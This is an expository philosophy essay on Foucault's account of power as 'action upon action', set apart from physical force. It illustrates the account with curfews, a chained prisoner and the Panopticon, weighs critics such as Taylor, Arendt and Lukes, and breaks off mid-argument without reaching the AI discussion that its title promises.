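# Power as Shaping What Others Can Do, as Distinct from Physical Force: Foucault's Account and AI

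## What Foucault means by power

Michel Foucault (1926–1984) was a French philosopher and historian who taught at the Collège de France in Paris from 1970. In his histories of the asylum, the clinic, the prison and sexuality, he developed an account of power that differs from the usual ones. He described power as a way of acting on what other people do, which can be exercised only over people who could do something else. He distinguished it from physical force, which acts on a body and leaves the person no choice in what happens.

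Two parents each want a sixteen-year-old home by eleven. The first sets a curfew and says that breaking it means losing the next weekend. The child may comply, bargain for another half hour, blame the bus, or stay out and accept the penalty. The second parent locks the child in the house at seven, and after that the child has no choice about where to spend the evening. In Foucault's terms, the first parent exercises power, while the lock, taken by itself, is force. But a lock can also be part of a longer relation of power, since a child who has spent one evening locked in may keep the curfew the week after.

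### The question of how

Foucault (1982) set out his account of power in *The Subject and Power*, an afterword to Hubert Dreyfus and Paul Rabinow's study of his work. He begins by saying that his theme over the previous twenty years had been the human subject rather than power. He means "subject" in two senses: a person under someone else's control, and a person tied to an identity through conscience or self-knowledge. He had to study power because people become subjects partly through relations of power, but he found no good tools for doing so. Economic history offered tools for studying production, and linguistics for studying meaning. For power there were only legal models of what makes it legitimate and institutional models of what the state is. Neither explains much about how a curfew works. A parent has legal authority over a minor, but the law hardly explains why the child leaves the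 party at twenty to eleven.

Foucault suggests studying power by starting from conflicts close to everyday life, such as opposition to the power of parents over children, of men over women, of psychiatry over the mentally ill and of medicine over the population. People in these conflicts attack the effects of power themselves. Critics of the medical profession, for example, in his view object less to its profits than to its uncontrolled power over people's bodies, health, life and death.

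In the second half of the essay, Foucault asks by what means people exercise power and what happens when they do. He puts these questions ahead of what power is and where it comes from, because he thinks those questions assume a single thing with an origin, a basic nature and a set of manifestations. Someone looking for that thing is likely to miss the complicated set of particular arrangements that the word "power" covers.

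Foucault also reports the objection that someone who asks only "how" may describe power's effects without relating them to causes, which makes power more mysterious. He answers that this objection assumes power is a single thing, which he doubts. The answer is fair, but it shows only that the critic has made an assumption, which might still be true. Foucault does not claim to have refuted it. He leaves the questions of "what" and "why" open, and asks whether it is legitimate to imagine one power that would answer all three questions.

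### Capacity, communication and power relations

Before defining power, Foucault distinguishes it from capacity and communication, which people easily confuse with it. Capacity is the ability to use, change, consume or destroy things, and it comes from the body or from tools. A carpenter, for example, has capacity over wood. Communication passes information through a language or another system of signs. A power relation exists between people or groups when the actions of some lead to actions by others.

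Distinguishing communication from power needs the most care because, as Foucault grants, to communicate is nearly always to act on somebody. Speech can have effects of power, intended or not, but in his view those effects are more than an aspect of speech. The child can learn from a timetable at the bus stop that the last bus leaves at 10.40. If the parent texts her the same words, the parent gives her the same information and also reminds her of the curfew and of what follows if she breaks it.

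Foucault's three kinds of relation overlap in practice, and each serves as a means to the others. In some places people have fitted them together into a regulated system, which he calls a "block". His example is the school, where pupils go to acquire aptitudes, a form of capacity. They acquire them through communication, which includes lessons, questions and answers, orders, exhortations, and marks that rank each pupil's worth and level of knowledge. The staff keep the school running through power, using enclosure, surveillance, reward and punishment, and a hierarchy with the head at the top. A grade belongs to more than one of these kinds at once, because a pupil learns from it how well she is doing in algebra and also has a reason to spend Sunday studying.

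Foucault calls such blocks "disciplines", stretching the word a little. They combine productive work, communication and power in different proportions. Monasteries and penitentiaries put power and obedience first, workshops and hospitals the task, and apprenticeships communication. Military discipline is perhaps saturated with all three. When he speaks of the disciplining of European societies since the eighteenth century, he means that they sought an ever more rational and economical fit between these three elements, not that people grew more and more obedient.

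### Action upon action

Foucault defines the exercise of power as acting in a way that modifies other actions. It is "an action upon an action", and the second action may be already under way or one that somebody might take later. He concludes that power exists only when someone puts it into effect, so there is no such thing as Power with a capital letter. This bears on whether anyone can be said to hold power. The definition also requires that the person subject to power remain someone who acts, with a range of possible responses.

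He then lists what the exercise of power does. It incites, induces and seduces; it makes things easier or more difficult; at the extreme it constrains or forbids absolutely. For example, a parent can make it easier for a child to come home early by offering a lift, make it harder to come home late by refusing taxi money, and induce punctuality by praising last week's. Only the last two verbs in the list fit the common picture of power as somebody saying no, and even an absolute ban differs from a locked door, because a person can break a ban. The word "constrain" is ambiguous, because a page later Foucault uses "constraint" for what chains do to a slave, which he places outside power altogether. The word alone therefore doesn't show whether a case counts as power.

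Foucault explains power partly through a play on words, as conducting the conduct of others. In French, *conduire* means to lead or drive, and *se conduire* means to behave; the noun *conduite*, like the English "conduct", covers both. Lorenzini's *Foucault, Governmentality, and the Techniques of the Self* identifies three uses of the idea in the 1978 lectures: a person can conduct someone else, be conducted by someone else, and conduct themselves. Two years later, at Dartmouth College, Foucault located government at the point where the way others drive individuals meets the way those individuals conduct themselves. A curfew works best at that point, when the child watches the clock even though the parent is miles away.

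Foucault uses "government" in its wide sixteenth-century sense, which covered governing children, souls, families, communities and the sick, as well as states. To govern, he writes, is "to structure the possible field of action of others". The field of possible action is the set of options open to a person, together with their drawbacks, rewards and likely results. A parent who sets a curfew leaves every option open, since the child can still stay out until two, but staying out now carries a penalty. That changes how she sees her other options, including asking nicely for an extra half hour. A parent can also structure the field without giving an order, for example by moving the family to a village with no night bus.

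The obvious worry is that so broad a notion catches everything. Foucault accepts most of the consequence. To live in society, he says, is to live in such a way that people can act on one another's actions, and a society without power relations is an abstraction. Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, agrees that the threshold for being in a power relation is low. If the concept is to tell cases apart, then, most of the work falls to the description of each relation, and for this Foucault names five things to establish. With the curfew as the illustration, they are:

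- the differences that allow one party to act on the other, such as legal status, wealth or know-how (the parent owns the house and pays for the phone);
- the aims of those who act, which may be profit, privilege or the exercise of a function (the parent may want the child safe, or may want to be obeyed);
- the means, from weapons and words to economic disparities, surveillance and rules, whether explicit or not (the stated penalty, and perhaps a phone that reports its location);
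- the institutional form, which may be as loose as custom or as elaborate as the state (here the family, with some law behind it);
- the degree of refinement, measured against effectiveness and against cost, including the cost of the resistance that it provokes (a parent who checks the phone every ten minutes may get punctuality and a second, secret phone).

Another consequence of this breadth is that calling something an exercise of power does not imply that it is good or bad. In a January 1984 interview included in *Ethics*, a posthumous collection of his shorter texts, Foucault (1997) says he sees nothing wrong in a person who knows more than others telling them what to do and passing on knowledge and techniques. He sees a problem when a teacher subjects a child to arbitrary and unnecessary authority, or a professor abuses a position over a student. Freyenhagen likewise concludes that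 there need be nothing wrong with parents bringing a child up to behave in certain ways, though for Foucault it is always dangerous, because any power relation can become fixed.

### Neither consent nor violence by nature

Two older ideas of power compete with this one. The first holds that power rests on agreement. Individuals give up some of their natural rights to a ruler, who may then command them within limits. Foucault allows that consent may be a condition of a power relation, or that a power relation may result from consent, but he denies that power consists in consent. An employee consents when she signs her contract. When her manager later gives her a Sunday shift, he acts on what she does that Sunday, whether or not she agrees with the rota, and her consent to the contract doesn't explain how he does this. The child is in a power relation without having signed any contract.

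Foucault rejects the view that violence is power's original form, its last resort and its true nature. Violence acts on bodies and things, and when it meets resistance it can only try to break it down. Power acts on a person's actions and has to take account of how that person responds. It can still "pile up the dead", in his phrase, and he doubts that it can ever do without either violence or consent. But he sees both as instruments or results of power, not as its nature.

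Freyenhagen observes that threats often connect violence and power. A threat, unlike a blow, works only on someone who can understand and weigh it. He also contrasts being pinned down by superior force with a person accepting certain images of the body as norms and working on her own body to match them. The second case also involves the body, but power works through her own actions, and often by attracting rather than frightening her.

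Foucault's distinction concerns how power works while it is being exercised. It leaves open how long a particular relation of power would last if nobody could fall back on force. A sceptic could therefore accept the distinction and still hold that every curfew ultimately depends on the possibility of locking people in.

### Power over others

Political theorists commonly distinguish power-to, the ability to bring something about, from power-over, the hold that one party has over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) groups Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt under the first notion, and the sociologist Max Weber and the political scientist Robert Dahl under the second. It places Foucault with Weber and Dahl because he remarked that talk of the mechanisms of power supposes "that certain persons exercise power over others". Foucault's term for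 the ability to act on things is capacity, which is a form of power-to.

Foucault is still an unusual member of this group. Weber defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out his will despite resistance. Someone could have that kind of power while doing nothing, whereas for Foucault power exists only when it is exercised. Dahl's test is whether A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Suppose a parent sets a curfew, with the loss of a weekend as the penalty, and the child breaks it. Dahl's test counts this against the parent's power. On Foucault's definition, the parent has already acted on the child's field of action, because staying out late now means losing a weekend. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that accounts in Dahl's line share the idea that A affects B contrary to B's interests. Foucault's definition doesn't mention interests,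 so it also covers a teacher who gets a reluctant pupil through algebra.

### From struggle to government, 1975–1984

Foucault came to this formulation late. Earlier in the 1970s he had studied discipline, the training of individual bodies through surveillance, timetables and norms, and then biopower, the management of whole populations through such things as birth rates and public health. In those years he described power in terms of forces. In the summary of his 1975–76 course, "Society Must Be Defended", he proposed to drop the legal picture of individuals who surrender their rights and to study power as relations of force that intersect, converge or oppose one another. He then asked whether war could serve as the model for analysing them. He already had doubts about this model. Paul Rabinow, editor of the *Ethics* volume, recounts that Foucault opened the course by admitting that his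 recent work had relied on a model of war and domination, which he now felt forced to reconsider as insufficient. The first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976) still defined power as a multiplicity of "force relations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes that passage as evidence of another strand in his thought, in which power helps to make people who they are as well as acting on what they do.

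Foucault turned to government in his lectures of 1978 and 1979. He traced the idea of guiding people through their lives from the Christian pastor and his flock to the modern state and liberalism, which he treated as a way of governing shaped by the constant suspicion that one governs too much. Lorenzini explains the move as a reply to critics, for whom resistance looked pointless if power is everywhere and even forms the individuals it acts on. If power instead works by conducting people who also conduct themselves, they have a means of resisting it. Lorenzini sees no sharp break, since Foucault was already speaking of an "art of governing" in 1975 and the new notion includes both discipline and biopower. That reading is compatible with Rabinow's account of dissatisfaction with the war model, and Foucault's 1982 essay supports both. In it he describes government as a mode of action "neither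 warlike nor juridical", which sets aside the models of battle and contract. He keeps some of the struggle, however, by picturing power and freedom as wrestlers who keep provoking each other.

In an interview in January 1984, five months before his death, Foucault said he was unsure whether he had been clear when he first took up the subject of power, and he now distinguished three levels. Strategic games are people's ordinary attempts to direct one another's conduct, in which the other side can dodge or try the same in return. States of domination are relations so fixed and unequal that those under them can hardly reverse them. Techniques of government lie between the two. They are the more settled methods by which people run institutions and households, and domination often arises through them. Freyenhagen finds that the texts are inconsistent about whether these are separate kinds of relation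 or parts of a single scale, and he judges the scale to be the more coherent reading. On that reading, a curfew would move towards domination as the child loses her chances to argue, evade the rule or leave home.

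## Where physical force ends and power begins: the man in chains

In October 1979 Foucault gave two Tanner Lectures on Human Values at Stanford University. They mostly traced how the idea of the ruler as a shepherd passed from Egypt and Judaea into Christianity, and how European states later took charge of their subjects' health, work and morals. At the end he listed the assumptions behind this research, beginning with what power is. *Omnes et Singulatim* (Foucault, 1979) describes people beating a man in chains. They are using force on him, not power. But if they can get him to speak, when as a last resort he could have stayed silent and died, they have caused him to behave in a certain way. In Foucault's terms, they have then subjected his freedom to power and brought him under government.

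The man and his captors are the same in both halves of the example, but what the captors get from him differs. They can lift his arm or turn his head with their own hands, but to get an accomplice's name they need him to speak, and he might refuse.

Three years later, in *The Subject and Power*, Foucault wrote that slavery is not a power relationship "when man is in chains", because it is then a physical relationship of constraint. The qualification matters because slaveholders wanted work from the people they held, and someone chained too tightly to move cannot pick cotton. A slave who works under an overseer but could slow down, break tools or run away is in a power relation as well as in bondage. In the January 1984 interview, Foucault said that even where one side seems to have total power over the other, a power relation requires at least that the weaker party can still kill himself,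 escape or kill the other. If no resistance were possible, there would be no power relation.

### The argument in steps

One argument lies behind all three passages, though Foucault never sets it out formally:

1. To exercise power over someone is to act on what that person does or may do.
2. A person does something, rather than merely undergoing it, only where that person could have responded differently.
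3. So people can exercise power only over someone who has alternatives.
4. If they take away every alternative, they can still decide what happens to the person, but only by force.

The first step repeats Foucault's definition of power, and the last two follow from the first two, so most of the argument depends on the second. Foucault supports the second step by pointing out that if people could not refuse to obey, power would amount to physical determination. Pushing somebody down the stairs and telling them to go down would then differ only in method.

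That is a good reason to distinguish power from force, but a critic could doubt that the distinction depends on having alternatives. In John Locke's example, a man happily stays in a room for the company, unaware that someone has locked the door. He seems to be acting without any alternative. The objection is weaker than it may appear, because the man would have stayed anyway. Whoever locked the door has not affected his staying, and so has not yet exercised power over him. Once he tries the handle, the lock does affect him, but only by physically stopping him.

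Foucault adds that people are under power "only insofar as they are free", which allows the same person to be under force in one respect and under power in another. The man in the Tanner lecture can't leave, so he is under force in that respect, but he can speak or keep silent, so he is under power when it comes to speaking. Anyone applying the distinction has to ask whether the person is free to do a particular thing, not just whether the person is free.

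### Changing the case

Suppose that guards are holding a prisoner and want the name of his accomplice.

Suppose guards beat a chained man to make him answer a question. Each blow lands whatever he decides, and to that extent it is force. When they pause to repeat the question, he knows from the earlier blows what will happen if he stays silent. The guards are now exercising power, because they are acting on what he might say. If they want nothing from him, the beating remains force as far as he is concerned, although it may be power over the prisoners listening next door.

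Suppose the captors threaten to beat the prisoner unless he gives them a name. He can still do everything he could do before, but refusing may now get him beaten. Foucault puts the threat of arms first in his list of the means of power. Patton (1989), in *Taylor and Foucault on Power and Freedom*, also reads him as saying that physical force is not a power relation, because it treats a person as an object, but that the threat of violence may be one. A threat can work even when there is no force behind it. An unloaded gun gets the name out of the prisoner as well as a loaded one does, provided that he believes it is loaded. Threats are still a borderline case, because most of them stay credible only if the people who make them sometimes carry them out. By then the threat has usually failed to get them what they wanted, since a prisoner they have shot, for example, can't give them the name.

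Suppose the guards threaten to shoot the prisoner's brother unless he talks. They don't touch the prisoner, and shooting his brother would be force against the brother. What they exercise over the prisoner is power, since he can still keep silent. But the man in Foucault's Tanner lecture could refuse to talk and accept his own death, while this prisoner can't take the harm on himself. He has as many alternatives as before, though he may be unable to bear any of them, and Foucault's test does not account for this change.

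If the guards drug the prisoner unconscious, that is force. A drug that made him talk however hard he tried not to would also be force, because his speech would be as involuntary as a scream. A weaker dose might only make him careless or sleepy, so that keeping silent takes more effort. Foucault says that power can make things easier or more difficult, which suggests that the weaker dose belongs with power. But it acts on the man's body and gives him no reasons to consider. The best available test is Patton's description of Foucault's subject as a being capable of responding in one way rather than another. As long as the prisoner can still stop himself before he says the name, the guards are acting on his conduct, which is power. He loses that ability gradually as the dose increases, so there is no sharp line between power and force here.

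Suppose guards lock a man in a cell and he stops eating. The walls physically prevent him from leaving, but he can still refuse food, so the guards may coax him, punish him or bring better meals. In *Bodies and power, revisited*, a talk about Foucault's changing account of the body, Butler (2001) remarks that people without appetite would be free from coercion, and that our wish to go on living makes us vulnerable to "those who promise us our bread". A hunger striker fights the appetite on which the guards' hold depends. If they strap him down and feed him through a tube, he still has not eaten, because they have stopped influencing what he does and returned to physical force.

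### Closing every possibility and forbidding absolutely

Two remarks on the same page of Foucault's 1982 essay seem to conflict. He writes that violence "closes the door on all possibilities", but also that power "in the extreme" constrains or forbids absolutely. If power can rule something out absolutely, it is not obvious how it differs from violence.

The difference may lie in the verb "forbid", since people can break even an absolute ban. "Absolutely" would then describe how much the ban covers, not how well it works. The end of the sentence supports this reading, because Foucault insists there that power is nevertheless always a way of acting on people who act or can act. But the reading doesn't explain "constrains", and it relies on an English verb in a passage that Foucault wrote in French.

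One can also stress the word "all". People who exercise power can remove one option completely as long as others remain, whereas violence, in the pure form Foucault describes, removes every option. Suppose the guards take away the prisoner's pen, so he cannot write to his lawyer. They have constrained him absolutely in that respect, but they have also acted on what he will do next, which may be to send a message through a cellmate. This reading covers both verbs and fits Foucault's explanation of the chains, that no power relation exists where the determining factors "saturate the whole".

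The end of the essay, where Foucault describes a frontier at which power stops, suggests another way to reconcile the two remarks. People who keep intensifying their power to make the insubordinate submit may eventually reduce them to total impotence, and victory over an adversary then replaces the exercise of power. "In the extreme" could refer to the approach to this frontier. Guards who tightened the regime month by month would be exercising power until the prisoner had nothing left to do or refuse. This explains how a relation can pass from power into force, but it does not settle the conflict by itself, because the sentence about forbidding places the extreme inside power.

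The reading that stresses "all" fits the wording best. It also implies that taking away an option is force with respect to that option and may be power with respect to the options that remain.

### How little freedom is enough

In the Tanner lecture, Foucault says that power can subject an individual to government however little freedom that individual has. If refusing and dying counts as an alternative, the freedom required is about as small as it could be, since nearly everyone who is conscious can refuse something and die for it. Even the slave in chains can refuse to answer a question. The 1982 example therefore proves less than it seems to, because the chains put him outside power only with respect to the movements they prevent.

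Foucault's statements also differ about which alternative a person must have for others to have power over him. In 1979 it is refusing what the captors demand, and in 1984 it is escaping the relation or ending it by killing himself or them. A prisoner can have the first alternative without the second. If guards put him on suicide watch, take his belt and razor, and leave him no chance of escaping or attacking them, then by the 1984 formula they no longer have power over him. Yet he can still withhold the name, and they can still threaten him until he gives it. The 1979 version handles this case better because it ties the alternative to the action the captors want.

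This threshold is so low that the word "free" does not distinguish a threat nobody could be expected to resist from a parking fine. Both leave an alternative, and both count as power. When a man gives up a name because somebody is holding a gun to his brother's head, people say that he had no choice, meaning that nobody should blame him. Calling him a free subject seems to deny this, but Foucault means only that the man could have acted otherwise, whatever the consequences. He doesn't suppose that people who submit wanted to. In 1982 he adds that the crucial problem of power is not voluntary servitude, and asks "how could we seek to be slaves?" Explaining what is wrong with the gunman's threat requires considering how bad the consequences of refusal would be, what the threatened person cares about, and how far that person could change the relation. Foucault's idea of domination covers the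 last of these, but he offers no measure for the others.

The low threshold also helps to explain why people who have every means of violence still ask questions, offer deals and recruit informers, because they need things that only other people can do. And it affects what critics of a prison should attack, since a governor could abolish beatings without changing the reasoning behind the prison's form of power. In the Tanner lecture, Foucault concludes that those who resist a form of power can't just denounce violence or criticise an institution. They have to question the reasoning behind that power, or other institutions with the same objectives and effects will take that institution's place.

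### Bodies under coercion

Foucault had not always distinguished so sharply between acting on bodies and acting on actions. Butler quotes a sentence from *Discipline and Punish*, his 1975 history of the prison, in which power relations have "an immediate hold" upon the body, which they mark, train, torture and force to carry out tasks. In 1982 he wrote that power does not act "directly and immediately" on others. The two statements seem to contradict each other, though Butler does not use the first to challenge the second. Counting torture as an exercise of power is also hard to reconcile with Foucault's 1979 claim that the beaten man falls outside it.

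Part of the answer is that a person has to act to carry out a task. Guards can drag a man to the prison workshop, but he has to sew the mailbag himself. Butler gives the French verb behind "force" in that sentence in a note. It is *astreindre*, to compel someone to do something, which suits an overseer's orders better than a shove. Torture fits less easily, though one can divide it, as Foucault does in the Tanner lecture, into striking someone and getting him to answer.

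Patton defends Foucault's consistency on broader grounds. He argues that in the books of the 1970s, "force" means a capacity to act and be acted on, not violence. Discipline works on a body that already has such capacities, making it more useful and more obedient at the same time. On this view, Foucault changed his vocabulary in 1982 but kept the idea that power always acts on something able to respond.

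Butler's reading raises a harder difficulty. Butler finds two ideas in Foucault and keeps both: power acts on a body, which implies that the body already existed, and power helps to form that body. In this reading, the body is where power can change direction and produce something that nobody exercising it intended, rather than something inert or a store of natural rebelliousness. The prison revolts that Foucault located "at the level of the body" are an example.

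In military drill, a sergeant pushes a recruit's shoulders back every morning for a year, and by the end the recruit stands straight without thinking about it. No single push left him an alternative, so each push was force. But the year's training as a whole looks like power, and it has changed the person who would have to refuse. Foucault could reply that drill involves more than pushes, since the recruit has to turn up, listen and repeat the movement. That is true, but he would then be conceding that force can be part of how a power relation works, and not only its outer limit. The free subject in Foucault's 1982 account would also no longer be a fixed starting point, because earlier power has helped to shape what the recruit can bring himself to refuse.

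### Arendt, Oksala and Maze on violence

The political theorist Hannah Arendt also separated power from violence, but she drew the line elsewhere. *Towards an Analytic of Violence* (Maze, 2018) compares her with Foucault, drawing on several of her books. For Arendt, power arises between people when they act together and vanishes when they disperse, while violence relies on implements, which multiply human strength. She granted that "the most effective command" grows out of the barrel of a gun and that people obey it instantly, but held that power can never come from a gun. In her terms, the guards who get the name by pointing a gun at the prisoner are using violence, whereas in Foucault's they are exercising power through a threat.

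Arendt's distinction helps explain why rulers with plenty of weapons can still fall. She argued that no government has ever rested on violence alone, and that even a totalitarian ruler who relies on torture needs a basis of power. In a prison, this would be the guards' willingness to turn up for their shifts and back one another. If they stopped, the weapons in the armoury would be of little use to the governor. Foucault can also describe the guards' cooperation as a set of relations in which people act on one another's actions. He can therefore describe guards and prisoners in the same terms, but those terms do not single out the collective support that the governor cannot do without. Maze rightly stresses that both thinkers hold that power exists only in its exercise and depends on the possibility of acting otherwise. They still classify the gunpoint confession differently.

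Maze builds on this common ground to define violence for use with Foucault. He defines it as what prevents people from acting otherwise, whereas power makes it possible for them to do so. Violence in this sense need not be physical, and Maze counts incentives, social norms and monetary persuasion among its forms. He argues against the philosopher Johanna Oksala, who in *Foucault, Politics, and Violence* (2012) limits violence to intentional bodily harm. Oksala fears that a broader definition would hamper research, discredit contested acts such as protests or damage to property, and make violence look like a necessary part of politics.

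Both definitions cover the beating. Maze's also covers painless restraint, such as a locked cell in which nobody hurts the prisoner, while Oksala's hardly does. Maze's definition comes close to Foucault's remark about closing the door on all possibilities. But Maze also counts as violence anything that merely lessens the ability to act otherwise, and most exercises of power make some option harder to take. He could count a bribe to talk as monetary persuasion, while Foucault would class it as power. He counts the sit-ins at the 2013 Gezi protests in Turkey as violent, along with the Molotov cocktails, because the protesters aimed to prevent a form of government. This is very close to the result that worried Oksala. Maze defends his usage as descriptive, so that calling a sit-in violent does not condemn it, but few people will hear the word so neutrally.

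Foucault counts a threat as power, even a terrifying one, because the threatened man can still affect what happens. Straps that hold a man in place are force, even if they cause him no pain. The distinction therefore doesn't depend on harm, or on the loss of options alone.

### Power and liberation

In 1984 the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that Foucault's account of power was incoherent. As Patton reconstructs the argument, Taylor holds that power requires somebody to impose something on a person who already has desires and purposes. Those desires must also matter. Someone who can't visit their family has lost freedom in a way that someone who can't buy a favourite soap powder has not. If power is an imposition, it must make sense to imagine removing it, and removing it is liberation. Yet Taylor reads Foucault as wanting to discredit the idea of liberation from power. Foucault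 would then be using the concept of power while rejecting something it requires.

Patton answers that Taylor treats power and domination as the same thing and considers only one kind of freedom, the absence of interference, which power takes away. Foucault uses "freedom" to mean the ability to act, which a person must retain for power to have anything to act on. Taylor's criterion implies that the captors of a man in chains exercise power over him simply by keeping him there, whereas for Foucault the chains alone are not power, and removing them widens the range of actions over which others can exercise it. Patton grants that many exercises of power do reduce freedom in Taylor's sense. Foucault can accept this without contradiction, since a threat can make refusal harder and still depend on the person's being able to refuse.

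Taylor's premise about liberation also needs qualifying. In the 1984 interview, Foucault says he distrusts the idea of liberation when it implies a true human nature waiting to be released from repression. He accepts it in the strict sense of a colonised people trying to free itself from its colonisers, and he agrees that liberation is sometimes necessary before people can practise freedom. But he denies that it is enough, because new power relations follow and people must then find ways to control them. A released prisoner, for example, may still have to report to a parole officer.

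This answers the charge of incoherence, but it does not resolve the soap powder example, which requires ranking one loss of freedom above another. Foucault relies on what Patton calls a "very thin conception" of the subject, a being that can act and respond, with no particular desires or purposes assumed. That conception gives no ground for such a ranking, whereas Taylor starts from what matters in a human life. According to Patton, Foucault's criticism instead shows that arrangements people take to be necessary have contingent historical causes and can change, and so it widens the range of what people can do and become. This might persuade a prisoner that his jail need not exist, but it would not help him decide whether to fight first for family visits or for better soap.

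## Whether anyone holds power: the watchtower and the classroom

Foucault denied that anyone has power in the way that a guard has a key, even though guards who question a chained man seem to have power in the most ordinary sense, since they have the keys and the guns. His best-known illustration is a prison that could run for a while with nobody on watch.

### The tower and the cells

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed this prison, the Panopticon, in the late eighteenth century but never got it built. *Panopticism* (Foucault, 2008), a reprinted extract from *Discipline and Punish*, describes the plan. A ring-shaped building surrounds a central tower. Each cell runs the full depth of the ring and has two windows, an outer one that lets in daylight and an inner one that faces the tower, so an inspector in the tower can see every prisoner's outline against the light. Side walls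 keep the prisoners from seeing or talking to their neighbours, so they can't plan an escape together.

The prisoners can't see into the tower either. Bentham planned blinds for its windows, partitions inside it and zigzag openings instead of doors, because a slight noise or a gleam of light would give the inspector away. His principle was that power should be visible and unverifiable. The prisoner always sees the tower but never knows whether anyone in it is looking at him.

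Suppose a prisoner wants to scratch a message on his wall, which the rules forbid, and the inspector watches each cell for one minute in ten. In an ordinary jail, the prisoner would wait until the guard had walked past and then use the nine unwatched minutes. In the Panopticon, he can't tell when he is being watched, so in any given minute he has a one-in-ten chance of being seen. If he dislikes the punishment more than ten times as much as he values the message, he will obey the rule for all ten minutes, even though the inspector watches him for only one.

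Foucault says that such a prisoner "simultaneously plays both roles", because he watches himself as the inspector would and behaves accordingly. Bentham was surprised that these buildings could be so light, without bars, chains or heavy locks. The cell still confines the prisoner by force, but his good behaviour inside it is an effect of power, because he could scratch the message but doesn't.

Foucault claims that "it does not matter who exercises power". If the director is away, his family, friends, visitors or even servants can take his place in the tower. Their motives don't matter either, whether they are nosy, enjoy spying, or are philosophers who want to study human nature. The more of these temporary observers there are, the more anxious the prisoner becomes. Foucault concludes that power here comes less from a person than from an arrangement of bodies, surfaces, lights and gazes.

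This is convincing about the watching but less so about what happens afterwards. Prisoners behave because they expect to be punished if they are seen breaking the rules, so somebody has to punish at least now and then. If a visitor's child sat in the tower for a month and reported nobody, the prisoners would soon cover the walls in messages. Somebody also has to decide who may climb the tower, what counts as an offence and how heavy the penalty is. The person in the tower is replaceable, but the arrangement still needs people who act on what they see there. Foucault is also working from a plan. Bentham expected that prisoners would come to watch themselves, but nobody had observed this in his building.

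The same extract opens with orders from the end of the seventeenth century for a town with plague. An official called a syndic locks each household in and takes away the key. Every day he calls the residents to their windows by name and asks after anyone who doesn't appear, in case the family is hiding someone sick or dead. He reports to an intendant, who reports to the magistrates. If the syndic leaves his street, he will be condemned to death. He has power over the households only because of his position in this chain, which also puts him under the power of the people above him.

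### What Foucault denies

The syndic fits a remark from Foucault's "Society Must Be Defended" lectures that Hendricks (2014) quotes in *Michel Foucault*, a handout of passages on power. Foucault says that nobody appropriates power as they would wealth or a commodity. People exercise it through networks in which they are always in a position both to submit to it and to exercise it. The syndic can't save his power over the street for retirement or leave it to a nephew, as he could with money. And while someone who gives money away loses what the recipient gains, the syndic's power over the households doesn't reduce the intendant's power over him.

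*Method*, a chapter in the first volume of *The History of Sexuality*, contains Foucault's fullest denial that anyone holds power. He writes that power is not something "acquired, seized, or shared", or something that a person keeps or lets slip away. People exercise it from innumerable points, in unequal and changing relations. Foucault therefore advises against asking who has the power over sexuality (men, adults, parents, doctors) and who lacks it (women, adolescents, children, patients). The answer would describe only a single moment. In the nineteenth century, for example, doctors first warned parents to watch their children's sexuality, but eventually psychiatrists dealing with the children raised questions about the adults' sexuality. A historian who had classed parents as holders of power would have trouble explaining how they became its targets.

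In *Method* Foucault also calls power relations "intentional and nonsubjective". He means that people exercise power with aims, often quite openly at the local level, but no person or group has chosen the larger pattern. He tells readers not to look for a headquarters, whether in a ruling caste, in the groups that control the state or among those who make the main economic decisions. Local tactics connect and spread until they form whole systems, which have a clear logic even though often nobody invented them.

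Suppose the head of a school publishes its exam results to attract families. Parents move to be near the school, and teachers drop the school play to make room for practice papers. All of these people could state their reasons, but nobody decided that the town's teenagers should spend every spring on practice papers.

In this example the individual moves are intentional and the pattern is nonsubjective, so the phrase is consistent. But Foucault also says that the aims of the larger system are "decipherable", which is harder to accept. The pattern may suit the firms that print practice papers even though nobody, including the firms, aimed at it. A historian who finds an aim in it has to explain how the benefit keeps the pattern going, for example by showing that the firms lobby for more exams. Without such an explanation, the system has aims only in a figurative sense.

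By 1982 Foucault was putting the point more plainly, writing that power "exists only when it is put into action". But he still held that certain people exercise power over others. He denies that power is a possession and that anyone must have designed the overall pattern, but not that particular people deliberately act on others.

Foucault also doesn't divide people into those with power and those without it. In *Bodies and power, revisited*, Butler takes from *Discipline and Punish* the idea that a subject neither has power nor lacks it. The passage Butler is reading describes people who struggle against power by pushing back on its grip on them. A pupil who hands in a blank exam paper does something like this. The school can rank her only if she writes answers, so the exam gives her something to withhold.

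### The teacher who never fails anyone

*The means of correct training* (Foucault, 1977), another chapter of *Discipline and Punish*, attributes discipline's success to simple instruments. People in authority observe those below them, judge them against a norm, and combine the two in the examination. Schools use all of these. Pupils in an exam hall sit where the invigilator can see them, and their marks later show how far they are from the standard. Most people would say that the teacher who will mark the papers has power over the pupils before she has marked anything, but this isn't obvious if power exists only in action.

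Some political theorists think it is a plain mistake to reduce power to its exercise, and they call this mistake the exercise fallacy. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, finds the label in the work of the philosopher Peter Morriss. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had already raised this objection in 1962, when they argued that Dahl's definition could identify power only where someone visibly exercised it. They pointed out that powerful people can often keep an issue off the agenda without a visible fight.

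For Morriss, power in general is a capacity to bring about effects. It can exist without being used, just as a vase is fragile even if it never falls. Lukes takes the same view in *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012), a dialogue with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward. He holds that agents can have power they never exercise, and power whose effects they don't intend, which may even follow from their failure to act. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, an article about the power of people who act on intentions, also distinguishes having power from using it.

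To have power over people is to be able to affect what they do. Someone can have an ability without using it, so someone can have power over people while leaving them entirely alone. Foucault would reject this definition, because he uses the word "power" for the acting itself. He is free to define his terms, but the first definition may be more useful.

Lukes argues that it is, with the help of three purposes that Morriss gives for having the concept at all:

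- In practical matters, people want to know what they and others are capable of. Lukes borrows the example of the CIA, which needs to know whom to bribe, and needs to know it before the official has done anything.
- In moral matters, they want to know whom to hold responsible, which can include someone who could have prevented a harm and did nothing.
- In judging a society, they want to know how far it frees citizens from the power of others and lets them meet their own needs. A police force that could arrest anyone at will is a danger even in a year when it arrests nobody.

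Suppose a chemistry teacher is allowed to fail any pupil who scores under 40 per cent. She has never done so in twenty years, because she always finds a few extra marks. How the two views apply to her depends on what her pupils know.

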